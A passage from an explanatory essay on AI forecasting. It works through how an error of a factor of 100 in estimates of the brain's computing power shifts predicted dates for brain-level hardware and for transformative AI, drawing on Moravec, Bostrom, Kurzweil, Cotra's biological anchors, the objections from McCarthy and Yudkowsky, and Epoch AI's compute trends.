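| How many brains could all the world's AI chips match? | Installed computing power | 3 times in 2025 | 4.2 |
| When will the largest training run reach a given size? | Training compute | 5 times a year | 2.9 |

The figure for installed computing power comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). New sales and the installed total are easy to confuse. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the total would eventually grow at the same rate. But sales grew much faster in 2023, and the total was still tripling in 2025.

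The 2.9-year training figure is based on total computation, while a brain estimate is a speed, so applying the figure to brains requires a forecaster to assume how long a brain-like system must learn. This row doesn't apply to the question of when a $1,000 computer will be fast enough.

These rates are uncertain. Epoch AI puts the growth in performance per dollar between 36% and 66% a year with 90% confidence, which makes a factor of 100 worth 9 to 15 years. For training compute, Epoch AI gives a range of fourfold to sixfold a year, which makes the same factor worth 2.6 to 3.3 years.

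### Growth that comes from larger budgets

Training compute grows much faster than chips improve because companies spend more each year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training the leading models rises 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold annual improvement in chips gives 5.2, close to the observed fivefold growth. Measured in orders of magnitude, about three quarters of the growth comes from higher spending.

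A hundredfold error in a training requirement may therefore take only 2.9 years to make up, but chips improve only about threefold per dollar in that time. The remaining factor of more than 30 has to come from a larger budget. If budgets stopped growing, the same error would take 11.5 years to make up.

Budgets can't keep rising like this for long. By Epoch AI's estimate, investment in AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. OpenAI and Anthropic can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. In Epoch AI's example, two companies start with a fifth of the total computing power and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples. Within five years, they hold about 80% of it. After that, they can keep quadrupling only if total investment more than doubles every year. If investment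 started at 1% of world output, seven doublings would push it above 100%, unless AI made the economy grow much faster.

Companies also get more computing out of their chips by running them for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that training runs lengthen by a factor of about 1.4 each year and could last a full year by around 2029. Epoch AI considers longer runs unlikely under current conditions. If runs stopped lengthening, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold, and a factor of 100 would be worth 3.6 years instead of 2.9.

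Supercomputers have also become more expensive. When Bostrom wrote in 1997, the US government had ordered a machine that would perform 3 × 10^12 operations per second for $94 million. In 2020, Fugaku performed about 4 × 10^17 for about $1 billion. Speed doubled about every 15 or 16 months, while speed per dollar, without adjusting for inflation, doubled about every 19 or 20 months. A factor of 100 took between eight and nine years with a growing budget and nearly 11 years with a fixed one.

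### Growth that slows or stops

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reports that the economist William Nordhaus found computing power per dollar had grown by an average of 55% a year since 1940, but by less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and about 80% a year from 1980 to 2001. Growth by a factor of 100 would take more than 17 years at the slower rate and about eight at the faster one.

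Progress then slowed again. AI Impacts examined the prices of graphics processors, the cheapest source of computing power at the time, and found that between about 2011 and 2017 they improved at a rate of tenfold every 10 to 16 years, instead of every four. Grace (2017) summarized the new rate as tenfold about every 12 years. Someone who relied on the older trend in 2011 would have estimated that a factor of 100 was worth eight years, but at the new rate it was worth 20 to 32. The evidence for the slowdown is imperfect because the older and newer figures use different measures of performance, though Grace thought this probably didn't explain the difference.

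When growth slows, the delay also depends on how far away the target is. Suppose computing power doubles every year for ten years and every three years after that. A requirement 256 times today's speed takes eight years to reach. One 100 times larger takes almost 24, because the last four or five doublings take three years each. The factor of 100 adds 16 years, whereas the formula with a one-year doubling time gives 6.6.

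If growth stops, the delay can be infinite. A forecaster who expects computers to become at most 1,000 times faster will conclude that they can reach a target of 300 times today's speed but never one of 30,000 times.

Bostrom thought Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond about 15 years, and that forecasters would then have to look directly at what was physically possible. He started from a supercomputer that performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second in December 1997. Fifteen years of growth at his doubling times of 12 to 18 months would multiply that by between 1,000 and 33,000, which gives at most 5 × 10^16. That is well above his lower brain estimate of 10^14 but below his upper one of 10^17. For the upper estimate, his remark that a tenfold increase would add only three to five years therefore relies on the trend continuing into a period in which he didn't trust it.

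### An uncertain growth rate

A forecaster who doesn't know the growth rate can't assign a single number of years to a factor of 100. Suppose performance per dollar is equally likely to grow tenfold every four years, as it did before 2010, or every 12 years, as Grace found in 2017. The factor is worth eight years in the first case and 24 in the second, an average of 16. Averaging the two growth rates first would give only 12 years, because the slow case is 12 years longer than that and the fast case is only four years shorter.

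Short periods give especially unreliable rates. According to Epoch AI, average performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. A factor of 100 would take 79 years at the first rate and fewer than seven at the second. The price of renting a chip can even rise for a time, as it did by about 30% in early 2026.

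An error in the growth rate matters more for distant targets. Bostrom's upper estimate was 16 doublings away, so the difference between doubling times of 12 and 18 months moved the date when computers would reach it by eight years. A hundredfold error in the brain estimate would have moved that date about as much.

### Moravec's moving date

Moravec forecast the arrival of brain-level hardware several times over 25 years, and his 2004 account of these forecasts makes it possible to see what moved the date:

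| When he made the forecast | Brain estimate, operations per second | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A project on the scale of Apollo, costing a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with the effort of a weapons laboratory | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

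The date moved by about 45 years. In 1974, he found that the price of transistors fell a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, the hundredfold increase in his brain estimate accounts for ten of the 45 years. The change from a few billion dollars to $1,000 is a factor of a few million, or about six and a half orders of magnitude, which accounts for a little over 30 more. The remaining few years are within the rounding of his dates.

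Budget and brain estimate have equal weight in the formula, because only their ratio matters. If each dollar buys p operations per second today, a budget of B dollars buys B × p, and the wait becomes

t = T × log2(N ÷ (B × p))

Spending 100 times more on hardware offsets a need for 100 times more computing power. Moravec applied this in his exchange with Hanson, using a model where AI needed 10^8 MIPS, a workstation provided 100 MIPS, and the cost of computing halved every year. With 1,000 researchers at ordinary workstations, AI would arrive in year 20. If the laboratories kept only ten researchers and gave each a machine costing $10 million a year, the hardware would be fast enough in year 14. Moravec didn't recommend this, because he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error and thought few uses would justify the cost of the machine.

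Published dates for brain-level hardware are hard to compare unless they are based on the same budget. If computing power per dollar improves a hundredfold per decade, two people who agree on the brain's computing power will still give dates 30 years apart when one means a $1 billion project and the other a $1,000 computer.

Another of Moravec's forecasts failed because of the growth rate alone. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec 1976, revised 1978) compared the brain with the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI research, which executed about a million instructions a second. By his count, the human visual system applied 10,000 simple operations to a million-pixel image every second, while the PDP-10 needed 160 seconds to apply just one, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. A second comparison, based on how many neurons could change state each millisecond,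 gave a gap of the same order. He concluded that a machine with a million times the power of the PDP-10, or about 10^12 instructions per second, could match a person.

Small computers almost as fast as the PDP-10 cost about $1,000, so a million of them would have cost $1 billion. Moravec expected that price to fall to $1 million in ten years. At the usual rate, a tenfold drop every five years, this would have taken 15 years. He expected a hundredfold drop in the first five years because cheap processors were about to go into washing machines, televisions and cars.

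Prices took much longer to fall than Moravec predicted. In his 2004 account, he describes a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers that Virginia Tech had just built for the record low price of about $6 million. It performed over 10^13 operations per second, or a little under 2 × 10^12 per million dollars. His target of 10^12 for $1 million had therefore become reachable only a year or two before, about 15 years later than he predicted. At his usual rate, a hundredfold error in the brain estimate would have put his forecast off by ten years, so his optimism about prices caused a larger error.

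### Bostrom's dates and the supercomputers

Bostrom forecast when the fastest supercomputer would reach each of his two brain estimates. He expected 10^14 operations per second between 2004 and 2008, and 10^17 in about 2015 if speeds doubled every 12 months or 2024 if they doubled every 18. (The formula gives the start of 2014 and the start of 2022, so he seems to have rounded up.)

Both dates were right. Network Computing's *Top Supercomputers Revealed* (2005) reports that IBM's BlueGene/L led the ranking of supercomputers in November 2004 with 70.72 × 10^12 operations per second. IBM then doubled the machine's size, and TOP500's *June 2005* (2005) lists it at 136.8 × 10^12, so the record passed 10^14 between those two lists. China's Sunway TaihuLight came close to the higher figure, 10^17, with 9.3 × 10^16. It led for two years, until the American machine Summit reached 1.223 × 10^17, according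 to TOP500's *June 2018* (2018).

This record is good evidence for the conversion in the period it covers. Going from 10^14 to 10^17 took 13 years, and the formula gives 10 to 15 years for a factor of 1,000 at Bostrom's doubling times. The date for 10^17 also fell beyond the 15 years for which he trusted the trend. But his forecast for 10^17 spanned nine years, and larger budgets helped the machines reach that level on time.

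The pace has changed since then:

| Period | Speed of the leading machine | Doubling time | Years for a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1997 to June 2005 | 1.5 × 10^12 to 1.368 × 10^14 | 14 months | 8 |
| June 2005 to June 2018 | 1.368 × 10^14 to 1.223 × 10^17 | 16 months | 9 |
| June 2018 to November 2026 | 1.223 × 10^17 to 2.198 × 10^18 | 24 months | 13 |

The slowdown began earlier in the list as a whole. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* dates it to 2008 and attributes it to the end of Dennard scaling. Under Dennard scaling, smaller transistors needed proportionally less power, so chipmakers could raise speeds without overheating the chips. In November 2020, TOP500 (2020) reported that the combined speed of all 500 machines had grown from 2.22 to only 2.43 exaflops in six months. At that rate, a factor of 100 would take about 25 years. TOP500's *LineShine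 Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that the November 2026 list had only 27 new machines, the fewest ever, and that the top ten had not changed since June.

Suppose Bostrom's upper figure was 100 times too low and a brain needs 10^19 operations per second. At his doubling times, the delay would have been seven to ten years. More than eight years after Summit, LineShine is still too slow by a factor of 4.5. If speeds double every two years, the record would pass 10^19 in about 2031, a delay of 13 years.

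But the ranking leaves out the largest AI data centers. Epoch AI estimates that the biggest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. Each H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which are much less precise than the 64-bit numbers used in the supercomputer ranking. At that lower precision, 10,000 chips reach 10^19 operations per second, and Colossus 2 reaches 150 times that. Whether a hundredfold error would still be delaying brain-level hardware in 2026 depends on whether a brain's work needs 64-bit precision and how easily a program can spread that work over many chips.

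Bostrom also warned that AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer than the owners of the best supercomputers for the same computing power. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows by a factor of about 100 in ten years. His uncertainty about which machines researchers could use was therefore as large, in years, as a hundredfold uncertainty about the brain's computing power.

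### Kurzweil's chart

Kurzweil plots the computing power that $1,000 buys against time and marks the levels of an insect brain, a mouse brain, a human brain and all human brains together. *Ray Kurzweil -- Moore's law extrapolations* (Ludwig 2004) lists the dates he read off this trend. A human brain's capability would cost $1,000 in 2023 and one cent in 2037, and that of the whole human race would cost $1,000 in 2049 and one cent in 2059. Going from $1,000 to one cent is a factor of 100,000, which takes 14 years from 2023 and ten from 2049. A factor of 100 is therefore worth 5.6 years in the first period and four in the second. Kurzweil's claim that large errors move the date by only a few years relies on this acceleration.

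Prices have fallen more slowly than Kurzweil expected. By Epoch AI's figures, an average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, a unit that counts one operation on 8-bit numbers as eight. In 8-bit arithmetic, $1,000 bought about 1.75 × 10^14 operations per second. Kurzweil's requirement of 2 × 10^16 is 114 times higher. If performance per dollar grows 49% a year, $1,000 will buy that much in about 2037, the year in which he expected it to cost one cent. Counting 4-bit operations would halve the gap, and including the price of the rest of the computer would widen it.

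The same figures support Moravec's last forecast. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^14 operations per second by about 2030, and it did by the end of 2025, at least at low precision and at the chips' theoretical peak speed. Moravec and Kurzweil used the same price, and their brain estimates differed by a factor of 200, but their dates were only about seven years apart because Kurzweil expected faster growth. At the current rate, computing power per dollar takes 13 years to grow by a factor of 200.

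*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* extends Kurzweil's chart and finds the trend essentially unbroken from 1900 through 2023. Its author expects doubling times of two to three years to be a poor guide to the future. The chart can support this view even though Kurzweil's date was missed, because a shortfall of a factor of 100 is hard to see on a chart that covers more than a century. AI Impacts points out that data that are wrong by an order of magnitude can still be useful for a long trend, but not for judging whether the last five years are on track.

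In *Singularity missed*, the neuroscientist and roboticist Filip Piekniewski (2024) complains that defenders of Kurzweil's chart are happy to slide its brain labels left or right because "we might be off by a year or two, who cares". The chart puts an insect brain in a $1,000 computer in 2001. A bee can fly for miles through unfamiliar country, find a particular kind of flower and return to its hive. Piekniewski argues that drones in Ukraine would benefit greatly from such abilities, but people were still flying them by remote control in 2024. He concludes that the chart is off by at least 23 years.

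He is right that "a year or two" is too short, since even if computing power doubles every year, two years make up for an error of only a factor of four. But his own figure doesn't measure an error in the brain estimate. At one doubling a year, a 23-year delay would mean that the estimate for insects was too low by a factor of 8 million. Missing software could explain the remote controls just as well, and Kurzweil calls hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient" in a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*.

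Piekniewski then carries the 23 years forward and rules out humanlike intelligence before the late 2040s. This assumes that machines acquire abilities in the order shown on the chart, first an insect's, then a mouse's and then a person's, but they haven't. By May 2026, Epoch AI was reporting explosive growth in demand for language models that carry out tasks on their own and write software, which no insect or mouse can do. A delay in matching a bee's navigation is therefore weak evidence of when machines will match human reasoning.

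## What happens when the estimate is used to forecast AI

Moravec and Kurzweil compared the speed of a brain directly with the speed of a machine, so a hundredfold error in the brain estimate became a hundredfold error in the hardware they thought AI would need. But an AI system also has to learn, and training takes far more computing than running the finished system for a few seconds. To predict when someone could train such a system, a forecaster has to convert the speed into a total number of operations, and the error can grow in that conversion.

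The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. It estimates when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The anchors are the quantities from biology that Cotra started from, such as the brain's computing speed.

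### From brain speed to training compute

Cotra's central figure for the brain is 10^15 FLOP/s. She guessed that an artificial system designed with 2020 methods would need about ten times as much, or 10^16 operations per "subjective second". A subjective second is the time a system takes to process as much as a person does in one second, which is three or four words for a language model.

Cotra next estimated the size of the model in parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. Neural networks usually perform a fairly steady number of operations per parameter. From that number and the pace at which humans speak and react, she worked out a range of 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second. She settled on about 30, so a system that performs 10^16 operations per subjective second would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

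Larger models need more training data. Cotra measures the data in "effective horizons". An effective horizon is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. It can be very short for predicting the next word and very long for running a company. The total is then

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the number of operations per subjective second, H is the length of the horizon in subjective seconds, P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of horizons the model has to train on. With a typical short horizon of 32 seconds, Cotra's median is about 10^31 operations, which implies about 3 × 10^13 horizons.

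The exponent α is about 0.8. Cotra's published medians allow a rough check, because one of her anchors uses the same formula with only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters. Comparing the data requirements at the two model sizes gives an exponent between 0.76 and 0.94, depending on the horizon.

If the brain figure is 100 times too high, the modeled system performs 100 times too many operations per subjective second. Because P is calculated from F, the system also has 100 times too many parameters. The estimate of the data needed to train them is then 100^0.8, or about 40, times too high. The estimate of training compute is therefore 100 × 40, or about 4,000, times too high, which turns a log error of +2 into +3.6. If data grows in direct proportion to model size, the exponent is 1 and the error becomes a factor of 10,000. Developers have moved toward that rule since 2020. A common guideline, named after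 DeepMind's Chinchilla model, is to train on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter.

One uncertain number enters the calculation twice, as happened in Sandberg's column count, so Carlsmith's range of four orders of magnitude for the brain becomes a range of seven or eight for training.

Errors in the other inputs grow less. If the true number of operations per parameter is 100 times higher than Cotra assumed, the model is smaller and needs about 40 times less data. An error in the horizon changes training compute by the same factor, but Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. In one of her examples, developers spend a fixed share of the training data on skills with the shortest horizon, the same share of what remains on the next shortest, and so on. The effective horizon of the whole task is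 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. Training compute then differs by a factor of about 150,000, far more than even the amplified error in the brain figure.

### How far the date moves

Cotra combined several anchors, including this calculation, and the brain figure affects them differently. The medians below are hers, and the weights come from a summary by Epoch AI, which gives slightly different medians for some anchors.

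| Anchor | Weight | Median training compute | Effect of a brain figure 100 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing done by one brain from birth to age 32 | 5% | 10^28 | 100 times more |
| Neural network, short horizon | 15% | 10^31 | 4,000 times more |
| Model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 100 times more |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 4,000 times more |
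| Neural network, long horizon | 20% | 10^38 | 4,000 times more |
| Computing done by all nervous systems during evolution | 10% | 10^41 | None |
| More than any anchor implies | 10% | Not given | None |

The genome anchor fixes the number of parameters, so the brain figure enters only once. The evolution anchor starts from the nervous system of a worm, because Cotra assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode. (If the human figure were wrong because each nerve signal takes more operations than expected, the worm figure would be wrong too, and this anchor would also move.)

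Mixing the anchors reduces the error only slightly. If the uncertainty within each anchor is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, the median of the mixture is about 3 × 10^35 operations. A hundredfold change in the brain estimate then moves that median by a factor of 1,400 to 2,000, compared with 4,000 for a neural network anchor on its own. A standard deviation of two orders of magnitude gives almost the same result. The reduction is small because the three neural network anchors have 65% of the weight, and the median falls among them.

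To turn training compute into a date, Cotra projected three trends. According to Epoch AI's summary, she expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years. When these trends are multiplied together, "effective compute", which counts efficiency gains as extra hardware, grows about 2.5-fold a year.

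GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. If that number grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach 3 × 10^35 in 32 years, in 2052. Cotra's full model also has a median of 2052, though the match is partly luck, since she expected faster growth before 2025 and slower growth later. Changing the brain figure by a factor of 100 moves the date in the simple calculation by eight years, to 2044 if the figure is lower or 2060 if it is higher. Treating the error as a plain factor of 100 in training operations would give a shift of only five years.

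The shift can be larger than that. Cotra capped spending at 1% of the largest economy's output. Once a developer reached the cap, effective compute would grow only through cheaper chips and better algorithms, at about 1.7-fold a year. An error that would have shifted the forecast by eight years before then would shift it by 13.

### Whether computing power is what is missing

These forecasts assume that computing power is the main obstacle to AI. John McCarthy, who helped found the field and ran the Stanford laboratory where Moravec was a student, doubted this from the start. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (May 1976), Moravec argued that the millionfold gap between computers and the brain explained the field's disappointing progress. He compared AI to flight. Building an aircraft with a weak engine is extremely hard, but "with enough power anything will fly", and engineers can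 refine the wings once the aircraft is in the air.

McCarthy replied within weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that even a billion times the computing power of the day might not produce human-level intelligence with the ideas then available. That is a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. He also thought existing computers could probably reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough. If he was right, an error of a factor of 100 in the brain figure was unimportant, because the figure was little use for predicting when AI would arrive.

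McCarthy also used Moravec's own numbers against him. At 160 seconds for each of about 1,000 simple operations, the laboratory's PDP-10 should need 160,000 seconds, or a little under two days, to analyze one image fully. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and a newer version of the machine would need only about nine hours. McCarthy argued that if speed were the only obstacle, someone should already be able to demonstrate a slow version of the brute-force solution.

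This is a good argument against Moravec's claim that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems, which McCarthy called "simply false". It is weaker against the broader view that computing power determines how fast AI advances. A researcher who has to wait two days for each image can't try many ideas, and Moravec stressed in his essay that faster machines would let people compare methods by experiment. McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase.

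The same disagreement came up again in 1998. Hanson pointed out that Moravec's examples of progress keeping up with hardware, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought those fields were limited by computing. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and Hanson saw no obvious reason why faster chips should help with those. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of both speed and accumulated knowledge. He also explained why AI researchers had gained little from existing supercomputers. His robot program never ran faster than about 40 MIPS on the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors, when his desktop workstation already managed 20.

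Pressed further, Moravec maintained that computing power was "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of the time. But he granted that other bottlenecks would appear if someone gave a few researchers 100 teraops overnight. That is 10^14 operations per second, his estimate for a human brain. So even Moravec didn't expect AI to appear as soon as the hardware matched his figure, though he did expect researchers to keep up with hardware that improved gradually.

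In the same exchange, Duch called speed "just one necessary condition". He recalled an earlier AI project that had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would make, but had achieved little. Moravec asked in reply whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only 1,000 times smaller than a person's, while he estimated that the computers AI researchers had used fell short by a factor of a hundred million. This shows that a large shortage of computing power can rule out human-level ability, which Duch had already accepted. Duch doubted whether removing the shortage would be enough.

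Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, made the most elaborate version of the objection in 2021, in a fictional dialogue set across several decades. In it, a fictional Moravec, speaking in 1988, estimates 10^13 operations per second for the brain and predicts AI by about 2010. He admits that he may be off by an order of magnitude in one figure or another, but says that two such errors in the same direction would shift the date by only "7 years or so". Yudkowsky's own character doesn't dispute the arithmetic, but answers that the date depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing AI takes at each level of knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate the first but knew almost nothing about the other two.

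Yudkowsky illustrates the point with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AI will arrive when computers can run on 20 watts, because machines and brains use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since researchers have found regular relationships between the computing used to train a neural network and how well it performs, but no similar relationships for its power supply. Those relationships are about neural networks, though, and don't show that a network needs as much computing as a brain.

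The dialogue is also unfair to the real Moravec. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a review of such forecasts, likewise records him as predicting human-level AI for 2010. But in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec expected only a $10 million supercomputer to be fast enough by 2010. He expected a $1,000 machine to reach that speed in about 2030, and he put "human equivalence" 40 years away. The choice of budget accounts for most of the difference between these dates.

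Cotra's defenders at Open Philanthropy replied that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of her forecast. They said she used the date when developers could afford to train a brain-sized network with 2020 methods as a soft upper limit on when AI would arrive, because developers would probably have found that way or a cheaper one by then. She was not claiming that they would actually use those methods. Her defenders also pointed out that forecasts like Moravec's looked fairly good compared with the common view that AI was not foreseeable.

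Under the soft-limit argument, overestimating the brain's computing power only makes the limit looser than necessary, but underestimating it can make the limit too low, and by a factor of 4,000 rather than 100. Yudkowsky had a different worry, that the brute-force route might not work however much computing power it used. He suspected that if a system like GPT-3 were scaled up to the size Cotra had in mind, its abilities would level off not far above GPT-3's.

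Cotra used her median as a central estimate, not an upper limit. According to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, this was a compromise, since she thought the calculation might give dates that were too late for some reasons and too early for others. This applies Bostrom's method of offsetting biases to a whole forecast, and it has the same weakness, because nobody had measured the size of either bias.

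### The models of 2026 beside the brain

Developers seldom publish how much computing they use to train their best models, but it can be roughly estimated. If training compute grew between 3.6-fold and fivefold a year from GPT-3's 10^23 operations in 2020, the largest training runs of 2026 used between 2 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^27. The Colossus 2 data center, which has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips, gives an upper limit. At 10^15 operations per second per chip, it could perform about 10^28 operations in 100 days if every chip worked at full speed. An estimate of 10^27 operations for the largest runs is therefore probably right to within a factor of ten.

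A brain running at 10^15 operations per second performs about 10^24 operations in its first 32 years. The leading models have been trained with roughly 1,000 times as many. Even if the brain runs at 10^17, the top of Carlsmith's range, they have been trained with ten times as many as it performs in those years. Cotra thought that a single lifetime's computing was too little to train an artificial system, partly because human technology is usually less efficient than nature, and she set the median for that anchor at 10^28. The models of 2026 approach that figure in raw operations and exceed it if better algorithms are counted. They are very capable but still haven't transformed the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so she was right to give this anchor little weight at the low end.

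The computing needed to run a model is much lower. Under the Chinchilla guideline, a model trained with 10^27 operations would have about 3 × 10^12 parameters and perform about 6 × 10^12 operations for each token. At five tokens a second, close to a person's reading speed, it would need 3 × 10^13 operations per second. That is about 30 times less than the central estimate for the brain and about 300 times less than Cotra expected a transformative system to need. A model that used only some of its parameters for each token would need even less.

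These comparisons depend heavily on what counts as a second of thought. Since 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer. A model that writes 100 tokens of reasoning for each token of its answer needs 100 times as much computing to answer at the same pace, or 3 × 10^15 operations per second. That is three times the central estimate for the brain instead of a thirtieth of it. The definition therefore changes the comparison as much as a factor of 100 in the brain estimate would, and neuroscience can't determine which definition to use.

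Chips are no longer scarce by this standard either. According to Epoch AI, the AI chips that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone had as much computing power as 2 million H100s. If a brain performs 10^15 operations per second, those chips would match 2 million brains.

A billion times the power of the PDP-10 is 10^15 operations per second, about what one H100 delivers. No one has built human-level AI on such a chip with the ideas of 1976, which fits McCarthy's doubt, though hardly anyone has tried. The methods that did work need far more computing power than he allowed for. Training a leading model on a single H100 would take more than 30,000 years. His other claim, that the computers of 1976 would be enough if programmed well, has no support so far. A PDP-10 would need more than two months to produce one token from a model of this size, even if it could store the parameters.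 A much more efficient program might exist, but nobody has found one.

Moravec's view that hardware sets the pace of AI progress has held up better. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that progress since 2020 has come largely from building giant data centers, and that no new approach has replaced the one Cotra extrapolated. Hanson's division between problems limited by computing and problems limited by knowledge has become less clear. Language models acquire much of their knowledge by training on text, so developers can now use computing power to give models more knowledge, as long as people have written enough down. Some forecasters go further and assume that computing power also drives progress in algorithms, because researchers need chips to run experiments. On that assumption, halving the growth of computing power would also halve the growth in what models can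 do.

Yudkowsky's expectation that systems like GPT-3 would soon level off has held up poorly. The best models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This is an imperfect test, because his prediction concerned the exact design and training methods of the time, and developers have since added training in reasoning. Alexander considers that an interesting change, but not the kind of break with the past that Yudkowsky predicted. Yudkowsky's forecast of when AI would arrive looks better than Cotra's. He expected it well before 2050, because he thought people would look for cheaper methods instead of waiting for the expensive one to become affordable.

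### How the forecast has fared

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022. By 2026, according to Alexander, most forecasts of human-level AI ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Nobody can judge how accurate her date is until the event happens, but some of her inputs can already be compared with what followed.

Alexander relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data to check a later model built on Cotra's. The largest error was in algorithms. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the review found about 200%, a threefold gain. Including the growth in hardware, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year. (Alexander gives 3.6-fold as the growth that Cotra expected. That is his figure for the actual growth in physical computing, and the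 trends in her forecast multiply to about 2.5.)

Cotra had said that she researched this input least. She based it mainly on a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She then slowed the rate to a halving every two to three years, because she expected progress on a transformative system to be harder than progress on a narrow test with a clear score. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies by roughly a factor of ten between tasks, and that it is faster at the frontier, where more remains to be improved. In the simple calculation above, keeping the 16-month figure would have given 2045 instead of 2052, a shift about as large as the one caused by a hundredfold error in the brain estimate.

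The same calculation can compare the brain figure with the growth rates directly. It starts from GPT-3 in 2020 and holds each growth rate constant:

| Annual growth in effective compute | Brain figure 100 times lower | Cotra's brain figure | Brain figure 100 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Cotra's rates) | 2044 | 2052 | 2060 |
| 4.8-fold (only physical computing corrected) | 2034 | 2038 | 2043 |
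| 5.6-fold (only algorithms corrected) | 2032 | 2037 | 2041 |
| 10.7-fold (both corrected) | 2029 | 2032 | 2035 |

Correcting both growth rates moves the date by 20 years, while changing the brain estimate by a factor of 100 moves it by three to eight years. The date in the last row, 2032, is close to the 2030 that Crox got by putting the new rates into the later model. But growth this fast would require budgets to keep rising steeply until then.

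Alexander concludes that a bad estimate of algorithmic progress was enough to spoil the forecast, and that correcting it alone would have brought the forecast very close. The table supports this only in part. He considers Cotra's projections of spending and chip prices nearly right, but small differences multiply, and training runs also became longer, which she had ignored. Her rates imply that physical computing would grow about 1.9-fold a year, while Crox found 3.6-fold growth. Correcting this growth rate alone moves the date by 14 years, almost as much as correcting algorithmic progress. As Alexander notes, the smaller errors all pointed in the same direction as the large one, so they did not offset it.

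Alexander does find that the highest and lowest anchors roughly offset each other, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the result. This agrees with the mixture calculated above, whose median is about ten times the medium-horizon anchor's, a difference of less than three years at Cotra's rates. But the mixture's median depends on the weights Cotra chose, which were 30% for the anchors below the medium horizon and 40% for those above it. Alexander can't tell whether the method worked as intended or the result was luck.

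He also argues that differences between the horizons matter little when a forecast spans twelve orders of magnitude. This repeats the insensitivity claim, and whether it holds depends on the growth rate. Cotra's short and long horizons differ by seven orders of magnitude in training compute. Growth of 10.7-fold a year would cover that gap in about seven years, but at Cotra's own rates it would take 18, more than half the wait she predicted.

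The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist had objected early on that a forecast with so many parts depended on only one or two of them, and briefly mentioned the thin evidence on algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research later identified a related problem, that Cotra gave the brain figure and the horizon wide ranges but used single fixed values for how fast prices fell and algorithms improved. Her forecast therefore put only a 10% chance on transformative AI by 2031. At a steady 2.5-fold a year, a date that early was possible only if training took less than about 2 × 10^27 operations, which is below every anchor's median. At 10.7-fold, the limit would have been 2 × 10^34, close to the median of the anchor she weighted most heavily.

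## Decisions that a factor of 100 changes

Forecasters express an error in the brain estimate as a number of years. Many decisions depend instead on whether a particular amount of computing power, such as the speed of a machine that a company already owns or a limit in a treaty, is enough. An error matters to such a decision if correcting it would change whether that amount is enough.

Suppose a machine performs A operations per second, and someone estimates that matching a brain takes N. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way, the true requirement lies between N ÷ 100 and N × 100. The machine is fast enough if A is above that range and too slow if A is below it. The error makes it unclear whether the machine is fast enough only if A falls inside the range.

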